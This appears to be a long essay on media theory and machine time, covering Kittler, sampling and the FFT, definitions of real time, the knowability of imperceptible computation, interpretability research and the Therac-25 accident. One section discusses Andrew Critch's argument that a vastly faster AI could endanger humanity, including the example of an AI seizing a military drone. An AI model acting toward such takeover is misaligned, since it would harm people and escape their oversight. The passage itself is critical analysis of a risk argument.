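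He counts writing as the earliest technology of this kind. Once scribes left gaps between words, they could copy, delete and exchange letters. But writing stores only symbols, so Bach could reverse the notes B-A-C-H (in German, H is B natural) in a fugue but could not write down or reverse the sound of the instruments.

The phonograph stored the sound itself. Edison played recordings of a cornettist at higher speed to make the playing more dazzling, and ran other music backwards. In the reversed music, listeners could recognise an instrument only at the end of each note, because the features that identify it are mostly in the first tenth of a second of the original. Nobody could remove or replace a passage on the cylinder, but film editors could cut and reorder frames. Digital media allow the most manipulation, because a computer stores a sound as numbers and can change any of them, or compute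 a sound that nobody ever made.

The philosopher Sybille Krämer considers this the core of Kittler's media theory. In her reading, which Kittler's translator Geoffrey Winthrop-Young summarises, time becomes a variable that technology can manipulate, and technology is a way of managing time. This explains why Kittler could treat the alphabet and the computer as stages of one development, after years of stressing the break between them. Her reading fits anti-lock brakes less well, because they store measurements briefly in order to act on the wheel in time to keep it from locking, not to rearrange the measurements.

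Some of Kittler's history needs checking. He credits Georges Méliès with a film in which a sausage turns back into a pig, but Winthrop-Young notes that the Lumière brothers made it and that no surviving copy contains the reversal. Winthrop-Young also wonders whether Kittler fully understood his own equations. Kittler's argument about delay doesn't depend on these details, and its mathematics is standard.

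### Sampling and the Fourier transform

A computer can't store a continuous sound, so it measures the sound at regular intervals, a procedure called sampling. The sampling theorem, which Kittler credits to Harry Nyquist, sets the minimum rate at twice the highest frequency in the signal. Below that rate, different signals can produce the same numbers. At 16,000 samples a second, a tone of 9,000 hertz gives the same values as one of 7,000. Kittler's example is a computer that plots satellites once a day and so can't tell whether they are moving east or west.

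The theorem applies to control as well as recording. According to Princeton University's *Real-Time Computing*, a system that takes 5 seconds to respond can control only processes that change no faster than every 10 seconds. A 5-second response would be fast enough for a business database but too slow for a machine that needs thousands of corrections a second.

To recognise or compress speech, a program usually has to know which frequencies the sound contains. The Fourier transform finds them by expressing a stretch of sound as a sum of simple waves. But a frequency is a rate of repetition, so a program can't measure it until the wave has had time to repeat. A wave of 100 hertz takes 10 milliseconds to complete one cycle. Speech analysis programs therefore collect samples over a period called a window, which Kittler gives as 10 to 20 milliseconds, before they calculate anything. He notes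 that the samples have to stay in storage until the window closes, whatever happens in the meantime.

Kittler puts human speech between 80 and 8,000 hertz, so 16,000 samples a second are just enough. A 20-millisecond window then contains

16,000 samples per second × 0.02 seconds = 320 samples.

To find out how strongly one frequency is present, the program multiplies each sample by the corresponding value of a wave at that frequency and adds the products. The direct method does this for 320 waves:

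320 × 320 = 102,400 multiplications.

The fast Fourier transform gets the same result with far less work. It separates the even-numbered samples from the odd-numbered ones, transforms each half, combines the results, and treats the halves in the same way. This avoids repeating many of the same multiplications. The work is roughly the number of samples times the number of halvings:

320 × log₂ 320 ≈ 320 × 8.3 ≈ 2,700 multiplications.

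The simplest version needs the number of samples to be a power of two, so a programmer might add zeros to reach 512. This raises the operation count to 512 × 9 = 4,608, which is still a more than twentyfold saving.

On a machine that performs a million multiplications a second, the fast method needs about 3 to 5 milliseconds per window, so it finishes long before the next window is full. The direct method needs 102 milliseconds, during which five more windows arrive. After one minute of speech, it would be about four minutes behind. At a billion multiplications a second, even the direct method takes only a tenth of a millisecond, so the same program can be real-time on one machine and not on another. But a faster processor doesn't shorten the 20 milliseconds it takes to fill each window.

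A shorter window reduces the wait but makes the result less exact. With 20 milliseconds of sound, the analysis can separate frequencies about 50 hertz apart, while with 10 milliseconds they must be about 100 hertz apart. Dennis Gabor formulated the general limit, which is that a signal can't be both arbitrarily short and arbitrarily narrow in frequency. Kittler overstates this limit when he concludes that operators at a British radar station tracking a V-2 rocket could know when it would arrive or what it was, but never both. The limit restricts how precise the two measurements can be together, but it doesn't rule out knowing both well enough to give a warning.

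### Real time and simulated time

Kittler concludes that nobody can analyse an event without delay. For him, "real time" means only that the machine processes one window of data in time to store the next. He dismisses as "myths" all theories that contrast delayed historical time with instantaneous electronic time. The French SECAM colour television system, for example, delayed each line's colour information by exactly the duration of one line, so viewers who thought they were watching events as they happened were watching a picture assembled with deliberate delays.

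His argument counts against the philosopher Bernard Stiegler's claim that live broadcasts, mobile phones and electronic payments erase the delay that human time and society depend on. *The Reality of Real Time* (Wambacq and Buseyne, 2012) shows that Stiegler sometimes describes this erasure as an accomplished fact and sometimes only as a tendency. It is not a fact about machines, because they shorten the delay but don't eliminate it. Stiegler could still be right that the remaining delay is too short for people to reflect in, but showing this would require evidence from people.

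The engineers' definition is stricter than Kittler's. He requires only enough throughput to process windows as fast as they arrive, while engineers also limit latency by setting a deadline for each result. Ten processors in a row, each working on a window for 20 milliseconds before passing it on, would never fall behind, so they would meet Kittler's definition. But each result would come 200 milliseconds after its window closed, which is fine for subtitles but too late for brakes.

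For Kittler, the opposite of real time is "simulated time", where it is impossible or unnecessary to keep up with events. His example is John von Neumann's use of an early computer to calculate the pressure waves of the first atomic bombs. A simulation can spend hours on an explosion that lasts a fraction of a second, or minutes on centuries of planetary motion. But the two can overlap. A weather forecast simulates tomorrow's weather, but it has to be ready before tomorrow. A program that transcribes an old interview overnight fits neither category, because the events were real and the result has no deadline.

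### The "real time" of online platforms

Outside engineering, people use "real time" to describe almost anything current. Laplante complained that a web search for "real-time" produced 232 million results, including a talk show, and that a search for "real-time lunch" led to a website for restaurant specials. He argued that every task has to be finished before the sun burns out, so if any deadline is enough, everything is real-time.

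Media researchers have studied this looser usage. In *The Politics of Real-time*, Weltevrede, Helmond and Gerlitz (2014) measured how quickly various online media produced new content, and found that the rhythm depended on the platform, its users and the issue. They conclude that each platform makes its own kind of "realtimeness" through its technology, its users' habits and its commercial interests, so real time isn't one universal frame in which events happen. For example, two services might receive the same news report at noon. Both could advertise a real-time feed, even if one lists reports by time of arrival and displays this one at once, while the other ranks them by predicted interest and displays it at three o'clock.

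Lupinacci Amaral writes in *Phenomenal algorhythms* that social media increasingly use algorithms to deliver what is "relevant" at the "right-time", while the idea of real time persists. *Temporalities behind the paywall* finds that platforms treat real-time delivery as their main goal, but the data they supply to outsiders is fragmented and out of sync.

The claim that platforms manufacture real time is convincing for feeds, where a company can decide how recent a post must be to count as current. It doesn't apply to every real-time system, because some deadlines are physical, such as the time before a locked wheel makes a car skid. Ernst values "real time" as a more precise technical replacement for the general idea of the present, but the term is more precise only if the speaker states the deadline and its source.

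### What "AI acts in real time" can mean

In engineering, an AI system acts in real time if it meets a deadline. Checking this requires knowing the deadline, how often the system misses it and what happens when it does. A speech translator that stays two seconds behind the speaker can qualify if the people talking can tolerate that delay. If its lag grows with every sentence, it doesn't qualify, however good the translation is.

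Language models have difficulty meeting hard deadlines because they write their answers one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time, so longer answers take more time. The developer can measure a typical response time but may have no useful worst-case time to put into Liu and Layland's formula. One remedy is to limit the length of the answer. Another is to divide the task, as Shin and Ramanathan describe for some scheduling methods, into a mandatory part that must meet the deadline and an optional part that may miss it. For example, a robot could always compute a safe stop in time and use a model's more elaborate plan only if it was ready.

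Some companies also use "real time" to mean that a chatbot can look up current information. This sense refers to how recent the data is, regardless of how quickly the chatbot answers. A chatbot that instantly gives yesterday's prices would not qualify.

A system works in real time if it responds by a set deadline. It still acts with some delay, because its inputs have always aged by the time it responds. It also need not be faster than a person. A program that has ten minutes to adjust the temperature of a greenhouse works in real time, though a gardener could check each adjustment before it took effect.

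## Knowing processes that are too fast to perceive

A gardener can check a greenhouse computer because the temperature takes minutes to change. Nobody can watch a processor in that way, and some media theorists conclude that people are shut out of the time in which computers act. Pieced together from several authors, the reasoning runs:

1. The decisive events in computation are shorter than any interval people can perceive.
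2. People can know what they cannot perceive only through instruments or concepts.
3. Such knowledge comes late or is indirect.
4. Therefore people cannot experience or share the present in which machines act.

### Perceiving, measuring, conceiving and intervening

Having "access" to a process can mean several things, and an example that Ernst mentions in *The Delayed Present* helps to separate them. A program called Sonar Power Manager uses echoes to check whether anyone is sitting at a laptop, and saves energy if nobody is. The sound is too high-pitched to hear. If the user sits half a metre away, it travels one metre there and back at about 330 metres a second, so the echo takes

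1 metre ÷ 330 metres per second ≈ 3 milliseconds.

The user doesn't perceive the echo. Someone with a suitable microphone and a recorder could measure it, which is instrumental access. Someone who knew the distance and the speed of sound could calculate the delay, which is conceptual access. Anyone can intervene by closing the program, even without knowing how it works.

People often have one kind of access to a process without the others. Astronomers can measure and explain the explosion of a distant star but can't affect it. Brewers controlled fermentation for thousands of years before anybody knew what yeast was. The argument above covers perceiving, measuring and conceiving but leaves out intervening, which matters most to a person a machine might harm.

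### Instruments as observers

Ernst gives the fullest defence of the claim that events below the threshold of perception can be known only through instruments and concepts. In *Time-Criticality* he calls technical media the "true archaeologist" of such events. The American media theorist Mark Hansen (2016), in *Medium-Oriented Ontology*, quotes a passage that goes further by calling measuring media "the crucial observers" in an experiment. Ernst adds that people set up such experiments using their culture's knowledge, but that electrical and quantum-physical laws also govern what happens in them.

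An oscilloscope, which draws a voltage as a line on a screen, illustrates what he means. An engineer looking for a faulty pulse of 10 nanoseconds sets the device to start recording when the voltage passes a certain level, and then studies a still picture of the pulse for as long as necessary. The oscilloscope alone registered the pulse as it happened. But it is an observer only in a limited sense, because it records whatever passes the chosen level, and a person or another program has to recognise the shape as a fault.

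The instrument also affects what people see. Ernst quotes the computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen, who wrote that the forms in recordings of the brain's electrical activity "mainly come from" the method of recording. An electrode on the scalp picks up the combined activity of many cells, so the smooth wave on the chart may not resemble the activity of any one cell. Barker's *Media Temporalities and the Technical Image* cites a related warning from the philosopher Vilém Flusser, who insisted that pictures made by cameras and computers are "not windows but images". A user therefore needs some theory of the device to distinguish the process from what the device adds.

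Barker gives the Fourier transform much of the credit for recordings of things that move "either too fast or too slowly for human eyes or ears". That is too much credit, since Edison's phonograph recorded sound with a needle and no mathematics. But he is right to include slow things. Glaciers move and mountains wear down too slowly for anyone to see, so people know about both through measurements and models. The need for instruments and concepts isn't specific to fast processes, let alone to computers.

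### Data that arrive after the fact

Hansen is the main defender of the claim that such knowledge comes late. In the chapter *Feed-Forward*, he says that his work has long dealt with computation at "temporal levels" that don't match the timeframes of human perception. He develops the idea in his 2015 book of the same name, writing in its *Conclusion* that consciousness comes to awareness "well after" the events that cause it. He uses "feed-forward" to mean that sensors can register those events in the meantime, and software can process the data and pass them on to a later moment of awareness.

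A smartwatch can detect an irregular heartbeat that its wearer doesn't feel. The watch collects a minute of readings, a program compares them with known patterns, and the watch vibrates. The wearer then knows about the irregularity and can decide to see a doctor. In Hansen's terms, the data bring into consciousness contents that "cannot ever be lived" by it.

*The Operational Present of Sensibility* (Hansen, 2016) takes from historians of science the idea that a person and a machine form an "assemblage", in which the machine supplies what the senses can't but doesn't expand perception itself. This seems right. A psychologist who reads on a chronoscope that a reaction took 187 milliseconds knows the duration, but doesn't experience the interval any more finely than before.

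*Against Clairvoyance* (2012), a set of notes on one of Ernst's talks, reports another of his claims, that the "missing half-second", the supposed gap between an event's effect on the brain and a person's awareness of it, is a "technical artifact". If this means that people learned of the gap only through instruments, it restates his earlier point. If it means that instruments created the gap, it is implausible, because nerve signals took time to travel long before Helmholtz measured their speed.

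Hansen doesn't think that lateness is always bad. In his worst case, consciousness gives way to the marketing of data companies, which do all they can to bypass it. In his best case, the data reach the people concerned and enlarge what they can know and do. *New Media Pharmacology* (2018) connects this double view with the *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both remedy and poison, and emphasises Hansen's belief that advanced media can enrich human experience. The two cases differ in who gets the data, though the delay could be the same in both. For example, a watch's reading might take a minute to reach either its wearer, as a warning, or an insurer that had bought it.

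Hansen's main illustration in the *Conclusion* is *Gatherings*, a performance by the artist Jordan Crandall. Crandall starts as a man in a café watching people go by, then becomes an analyst who interprets movements on an intelligence agency's screens, and finally gives way to computers that find patterns no human could see. Hansen takes from this that people are "implicated" in their technical surroundings rather than observing them from outside. The performance illustrates the idea vividly, but it can't show how much of ordinary life works that way.

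Hansen mostly treats Ernst as an ally. In *The Ontology of Media Operations*, he draws on Ernst to argue, against the media theorist Bernhard Siegert, that technical media do things that culture doesn't determine. But Ernst wants to study what happens inside machines first and relate it to human experience afterwards, while Hansen is looking for the role that consciousness can still play. Ernst can treat a measurement as complete once the device has made it, whereas for Hansen much depends on whether the measurement reaches anyone. On the question of knowledge, Hansen's emphasis is better, because people learn nothing from a log file that nobody reads.

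### Cognition without awareness

Both theorists start from a contrast between conscious people and fast machines. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles blurs this contrast in *Unthought* (2017), where she argues that much of human cognition also takes place below awareness. She defines cognition as a process that interprets information in contexts that connect it with meaning. This definition covers a person's automatic recognition of a face and much of what computers do, though she doesn't claim that computers are conscious.

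In *unthought meets the assemblage brain*, Hayles and the theorist Tony Sampson approach the relation between people and computers differently. Hayles starts from biosemiotics, the study of how living things interpret signs, while Sampson is interested in the behaviour of larger assemblages that include more than humans.

Her definition is so broad that we learn little about how well a program understands anything by calling it "cognitive". But the definition exposes an assumption in the argument that people can't share the machine's present. That argument is much more convincing if "people" means only their conscious awareness. Someone who touches a hot pan pulls their hand away before feeling pain. They were absent from the decisive moment only if we leave out the rest of their nervous system, which acted in time.

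### Signals that outrun nerves

Bernard Stiegler, who thought that live media threaten the delay human time depends on, also argued from speed. In his later writings on automation he compared digital networks with the human nervous system and put the ratio in the millions. A ratio of that size is about transmission. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 million metres a second and an impulse in a fast human nerve perhaps 50, so

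200,000,000 ÷ 50 = 4,000,000.

Signals travel about four million times faster through a network than along a nerve, but decisions made over a network aren't faster than a person's by the same ratio, because response time also depends on distance and processing. A signal takes 28 milliseconds to travel the roughly 5,600 kilometres from London to New York, longer than the 20 milliseconds an impulse takes to travel about a metre from the brain to the hand. Most of a person's 200-millisecond reaction goes on sensing the stimulus, processing it in the brain and contracting a muscle, not on travel along the nerves. A computer's response also includes calculation time, which can range from microseconds to hours.

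Stiegler's comparison therefore supports a claim about how quickly messages spread, but not one about judgement. *Technics beyond the temporal object* finds a different tension in his work. He shows that technology operates beyond the grasp of consciousness, yet he considers it only on the scale of consciousness. A system could affect a person's heart rate, sleep or credit rating without disturbing their sense of time, and an account centred on consciousness would explain little about such effects.

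### Listening to computers

It may be possible to turn a process that people can't perceive directly into a form they can. The media scholar Shintaro Miyazaki uses sound to do this. His word "algorhythm" combines "algorithm" and "rhythm", and refers to the pattern in time that results when physical matter carries out instructions written as code. In *Algorhythmics*, he presents the study of these patterns as a way of understanding computation.

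In *Time-Criticality*, Ernst quotes an 1808 remark by the physicist Hans Christian Ørsted that helps to explain why sound is suitable. When a string vibrates slowly, a person can see each movement. As it speeds up, the movements merge into a blur, and then the string produces a deep tone, which rises until the ear can no longer hear it. A listener can't count the vibrations in a tone, but hears their rate as pitch. People can thus perceive a fast process as a single quality without perceiving its individual events.

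Early computer engineers used a "noise probe" to listen to their machines. Active Archives' *a close listening to the technical workings of computers and their networks* quotes Miyazaki's account of the probe. Miyazaki learned about it from Burton, the chief engineer of the project to rebuild an early Manchester computer. Engineers could attach the probe to different parts of the machine, such as a circuit that stored one bit or a line that carried data. They listened while programs ran and moved the probe around to explore the machine by ear.

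On a slow machine this could be quite informative. Suppose each instruction takes 1.2 milliseconds and a faulty program keeps repeating the same eight instructions. One round takes

8 × 1.2 milliseconds = 9.6 milliseconds,

so the loop repeats about 104 times a second, which is a low hum. An engineer used to hearing a varied crackle would know at once that the program was stuck. The hum wouldn't reveal which instruction was wrong, and another loop of the same length would hum at the same pitch.

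On a one-gigahertz processor, a loop of eight cycles repeats 125 million times a second, thousands of times the highest frequency people can hear. To make it audible, someone has to slow the signal down or find a slower rhythm in it. Monoskop's *Institute for Algorhythmics* describes an art and research project that makes the signals of wireless networks, mobile phones and digital television audible. Many people heard one of these rhythms by accident, when an older mobile phone made a nearby loudspeaker buzz. The phone sent its data in about 217 bursts a second, on a radio wave that oscillated hundreds of millions of times a second. People could hear the rhythm of the bursts in the buzz, but not the radio wave's oscillation or what the caller was saying.

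Coletta and Kitchin (2017) apply Miyazaki's term "algorhythm" to cities, where networks of sensors, meters and controllers monitor and regulate the rhythms of urban life. An algorhythm in this sense can be a cycle of traffic lights, which is slow enough to time with a stopwatch. The concept helps describe how software sets the pace of a street, but it no longer has much to do with imperceptible speed.

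### How people might look to a fast AI

In *slow motion videos as ai risk intuition pumps*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch describes how humans would look to a much faster AI. He wanted to persuade people that AI could endanger humanity, but when he told them one story of how this might happen, they thought of a way to prevent it and stopped worrying. So he began by telling them that transistors can fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells, and showed them a slow-motion film of people barely moving at a railway station. He then asked them to imagine AI acting all over the world at that speed. In one calendar year it would have 10 million "subjective years", surrounded by humans who seemed as still as plants or rocks.

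Critch tried the comparison on around 30 people and showed the film to about half of them. He thought those who watched it spent considerably more time coming up with their own ideas of what could go wrong. His impression, which came from conversations, suggests that the film gets people thinking but doesn't show that their ideas are accurate.

Commenters on the post looked into the numbers. One supposed that the factor of 10 million came from dividing a processor's clock rate by the rate at which a brain cell can fire:

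1,000,000,000 per second ÷ 100 per second = 10,000,000.

But a single transistor switch isn't comparable to a thought, because an AI model needs an enormous number of such operations to produce one useful output. Others considered a 10-million-fold speed advantage very unlikely, though one of them found a hundredfold advantage plausible and thought most of the argument still held.

Another commenter worked out that the film, apparently shot at 1,300 frames a second and played at 50, slows events by a factor of only 26. At a factor of 10 million, two minutes of film would cover 12 microseconds, in which a person walking normally moves about 0.02 millimetres. The film conveys a modest difference in speed, and viewers have to extrapolate to the much larger one.

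The more serious objection is that faster calculation doesn't make the physical world faster. Moving an object 100 times as fast takes 10,000 times the energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so an AI that took over a military drone couldn't fly it at 100 times its normal speed. A plan that depends on people answering letters or building factories also can't move faster than those people do. One reply was that this gives an advantage to any AI that needs people less, and to any person who delegates more decisions to AI. That reply is sound, and it doesn't depend on a particular speed ratio, since even a modest delay matters to competitors.

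One commenter also worried that the film presents AI as "human-but-faster", although AI may represent the world quite differently from people. The phrase "subjective years" adds to this impression. A processor that completes 200 million cycles while someone reaches for a key doesn't necessarily experience a wait. Critch's argument requires only that a system can take many steps before people can take one, whether or not it experiences that time.

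### Light waves, chemical reactions and nerve cells

People deal successfully with many natural processes that are far too fast to perceive. Visible light, for example, oscillates about 500 trillion times a second, yet manufacturers can reduce reflections from spectacle lenses by coating them with a layer about 100 nanometres thick. Light that bounces off the back of the layer travels about half a wavelength further than light that bounces off the front, so the two waves largely cancel out. Manufacturers have to know the wavelength and control the thickness, but they don't have to observe individual oscillations.

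People can influence a process that is too fast to perceive by changing its conditions rather than acting on its individual events. A chemical bond can break in less than a trillionth of a second, but chemists control reactions by changing the temperature, the concentration or the catalyst. An impulse in a nerve cell lasts about a millisecond, and a dentist can block such impulses with an injection before drilling. The patient has never perceived an individual impulse, but notices that the tooth doesn't hurt.

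The claim that imperceptible things are knowable only through instruments or concepts is close to true by definition. People do see colours and hear tones, however, so "perceive" has to mean perceiving the separate events. These examples are consistent with the claim, but they show that such knowledge can be extremely good and that people can understand or control a process they can't perceive.

The claim about decisive events depends on what counts as decisive. A bank's program may reject a loan application by comparing the applicant's score with a minimum score, which takes a few nanoseconds. But the result depends mainly on the minimum, which the bank's managers may have chosen at a two-hour meeting. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused them would learn more from the minutes of that meeting than from measuring the computation more precisely. When two trading programs race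 to reach an exchange, however, a tiny difference in timing does settle the outcome.

Knowledge through concepts also needn't be late. A programmer can prove before a program runs that it will never divide by zero, just as an astronomer can calculate an eclipse years ahead. Measurements come after the event, but so does perception. Ernst cites the medieval philosopher Nicole Oresme, who argued that an animal that sensed only the present and had no memory couldn't hear sound, because a sound is always already in motion. For this reason Ernst finds no present moment in the perception of sound. If he is right, lateness can't distinguish knowledge of machines from ordinary hearing. The two can still differ in how late the knowledge comes and whether there is still time to use it.

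Ernst also undermines the conclusion by writing that in technologies "there is no present at all", only various technical timings. If machines have no present, people can't be excluded from it. In a looser and more practical sense, two sides share a present if each can respond to the other in time, as two people do on the telephone. A word processor meets this condition whenever it puts a letter on the screen and then waits for the next key press. The conclusion holds only if sharing a present requires perceiving every event in a process, which people can't do even with a candle flame.

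### What is different about machines that act on people

Many computers collect data about a person and act on it, whereas a light wave behaves the same way whoever is looking. According to the notes in *Against Clairvoyance*, Hansen says that present-day media shape sensation before the self and consciousness emerge. Online advertising is a more everyday example. While a web page loads, software may offer the advertising space to bidders, along with facts about the visitor, and complete the auction in about a tenth of a second. The visitor sees the winning advertisement but not the losing bids or the facts that prompted them.

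The auction is hidden mainly because it happens on other people's computers and they don't publish it. Even if it took an hour, the visitor wouldn't see it. Scholz, in *Sensing the 'Contemporary Condition'*, describes environments full of sensors that largely operate "on their own terms" and at a time scale too short for the senses, but a company or a public authority usually sets those terms. Chemists don't need anyone's permission to study a reaction, but a researcher who wants to study an auction may need the owner's code and records, and the owner can refuse. The owner can also change the program overnight, which may make even a careful measurement out of date. If the program is a trained AI model, even its owners may not learn much from the code.

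Speed matters when a machine adjusts to a person's behaviour. If a program updates its prices every millisecond and a customer needs 200 milliseconds to react, it can make 200 changes before the customer responds, so the customer is responding to a price that is already out of date. Some natural processes, such as chemical reactions, are also fast, but they don't adjust to the behaviour of the person studying them.

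A fast machine that acts on people can be entirely welcome. The safety switch in a household fuse box compares the current that flows out with the current that returns. If some is missing, it may be passing through somebody's body, and the switch can cut the power within a few hundredths of a second. No one could intervene in that time, but no one needs to, because engineers decided beforehand what the switch would do, residents can check that it works with a test button, and a false alarm does little more than turn off the lights. Residents would have good reason to worry about even a much slower switch if it chose among many actions, using data they couldn't see and rules the manufacturer could change.

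## Whether slowing a process down makes it understandable

Slowing a program down makes it understandable if speed is the only obstacle, as it is for some programs. With others, a person can follow every step and still have no idea why the program gave its answer. Theorists of imperceptible computation often treat speed and this second obstacle as one problem, although they need different remedies.

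### A sorting program and a neural network at one step per second

A program can sort numbers by comparing neighbours and swapping any pair in the wrong order. Given 5, 2, 4, 1 and slowed to one comparison a second, it swaps the 5 with the 2, the 4 and the 1 in turn, so the largest number is at the end after three seconds. Three more comparisons put the rest in order. Someone watching would probably work out the method and could then predict what the program would do with any other list. Sorting a million numbers would take about 500 billion comparisons, or nearly 16,000 years at this speed, but nobody would need to watch, because the rule stays the same.

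Now imagine a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. It passes numbers through layers of simple units, which multiply their inputs by stored numbers called weights and add up the results. Nobody chose the weights by hand, because a training program adjusted them until the answers were mostly right. With 784 pixels, 30 units in the middle layer and 10 outputs, one for each digit, the network needs

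784 × 30 + 30 × 10 = 23,820 multiplications.

At one calculation a second, this takes about 6.6 hours. An observer with a calculator could check that a brightness of 0.8 times a weight of −0.13 is −0.104, and would eventually see that the output for "zero" was the largest. But they wouldn't know why the picture counted as a zero and not a six. To predict the answer for the next picture, they would probably have to do all the calculations again.

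The network is harder to understand than the long sort because the observer has a short rule that describes the sorting program and none for the network. The number of steps can't explain the difference, since the network finishes within a day and the sort takes millennia. The observer has no such rule for a language model either, and its computation is also long. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token, so at one operation a second it would take about 500 years to produce the first token, which may be only part of a word.

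The information scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why algorithms are opaque, none of which has to do with speed. Companies keep them secret, most people can't read code, and the mathematics of machine learning doesn't match the way people reason.

### Fazi and Berry on what people cannot read

In *Beyond Human*, Fazi (2021) builds on Burrell's third reason by arguing that the abstractions of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) are "incommensurable" with human ones, meaning that there is no common standard for comparing them. A person might recognise a zero as an upright oval, while a network picks out patterns of lighter and darker pixels that, in her view, no person would or could have abstracted. She thinks that communicating an abstraction requires some shared experience, which people and machines don't have. Displaying the network's calculation would therefore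 hardly count as understanding, even if somebody could carry it out. She ends by suggesting that researchers who open the black box may find "nothing to translate".

Fazi takes the word "incommensurable" from the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who applied it to rival scientific theories. As she notes, Kuhn held that a term with no equivalent in another theory can be interpreted even if it can't be translated. This leaves more room for explanation than her ending suggests. Shared experience also seems unnecessary for explaining something that isn't a partner in conversation. Chemists, for example, explain reactions well enough to control them without sharing any experience with molecules.

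David Berry, a theorist of digital culture, reaches a similar conclusion from Kittler's argument that software is nothing but voltages in hardware. Berry argues in *Vector Theory* (2026) that those voltages at least represented discrete symbols that someone could in principle read. The weights of a language model are "calculable" but not "legible", because a single weight has no meaning and the model's behaviour comes from billions of them together. He calls this opacity ontological, meaning that better research methods won't remove it. In his view, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do, have found isolated circuits but nothing like a model's knowledge as a whole. He also distrusts the field because much of its research comes from the companies that sell the models.

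Berry is right about single weights, but it doesn't follow that nobody can read anything in a model. He compares a model to a hurricane, which people can't understand by studying one oxygen molecule and have to study through the pressure across the whole sky. Meteorologists map that pressure, and it helps them explain where the storm is going. The comparison suggests that researchers should look for meaning at a larger scale, though experiments have to test whether they can find it there.

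### Turning a model's activations into sentences

One such experiment came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in English. Activations are the temporary numbers that a model computes while it processes a text. They trained another copy to reconstruct these numbers from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that they needed the second copy because nobody knows what the activations encode, so nobody can check a description directly. Training instead favours descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction.

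In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about someone who sees a carrot and grabs it. The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the second line. The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

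The method also helped explain why early versions of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a foreign speaker well before it wrote a foreign word. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They eventually found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

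This is fairly strong evidence against the view that there is nothing to read. Editing the description changed the poem, so the description reflected something the model used. But the edit worked only about half the time, and the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. The rest may be what Fazi considers untranslatable, or it may only reflect imperfect training. The descriptions also contain invented details, so a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions.

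An accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a meaningful description. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. Even a good description covers only what a model represents at one moment, not the steps by which the weights produced that representation.

Nobody has yet explained a large model as completely as a programmer can explain a sorting program. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to work more immediately useful for safety. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). These changes fit Berry's observation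 that the successes so far are partial. They are weak evidence that full understanding is impossible, since Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate misbehaving models now.

### Recording, replay and single-stepping

When a program's steps do make sense, programmers have several ways to get more time to examine them. They can log what the program does and read the log afterwards, replay a run by giving the program the same inputs again, or single-step it with a debugger, which halts the program after each instruction and displays the values in memory. Replay is close to what Kittler called time axis manipulation.

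These methods work well for a program that runs alone, but they can fail when several tasks share data. Suppose a counter stands at 5, and two tasks each read it, add one and write the result back. If the second task reads the counter before the first has written its result, both write 6, and one addition is lost. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the relative timing of the tasks. A programmer who steps through one task and then the other will see the counter go correctly to 6 and then to 7.

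Recording can hide the same fault. Suppose the two tasks collide only when they start within 2 microseconds of each other. If writing to the log delays one of them by 10 microseconds, the collision may stop happening when logging is on. Replay fails if the record leaves out anything that affected the run, such as the exact moment a key press arrived.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine that treated patients with X-rays or an electron beam. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed how a race condition in its software contributed to two deaths at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She quickly corrected the letter and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far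 below the prescribed 180 rads, so she pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later.

The error needed this sequence of events:

1. The operator enters the wrong mode, "x". The set-up task loads the beam settings for X-rays and begins to set the magnets that steer the beam, which takes about 8 seconds.
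2. The program runs a delay routine several times while it sets the magnets. The routine checks for edits only while a certain flag is on, but it turns this flag off at the end of its first run. After that, it misses any edit.
3. The operator reaches the bottom of the screen, and the keyboard task marks data entry as complete. She then moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom, all within the 8 seconds.
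4. Another task reads the corrected mode and moves a turntable into the position for electrons.
5. The magnets are ready. The set-up task finds data entry marked as complete and moves on without reading the mode again, so the beam settings are still those for X-rays.
6. The screen displays "e" and "beam ready", and the operator starts the beam.

X-ray treatment needs a much stronger electron beam, because most of its energy is lost when a metal target converts it into X-rays. When the turntable was in the electron position, the target was out of the way and the strong beam reached the patient.

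Engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the malfunction. The centre started using it again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had done, and they found that the error appeared only when they edited the data quickly. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. An AECL engineer who tried the next day couldn't produce it until Hager told him to type faster.

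The engineers missed the fault in slow tests because only the typing was slow. If they could have slowed the operator, the program and the magnets by the same factor, the correction would still have fallen within the time the magnets took to set. The error was time-critical but not microtemporal, since 8 seconds is long enough to perceive and the operator remembered every key she had pressed.

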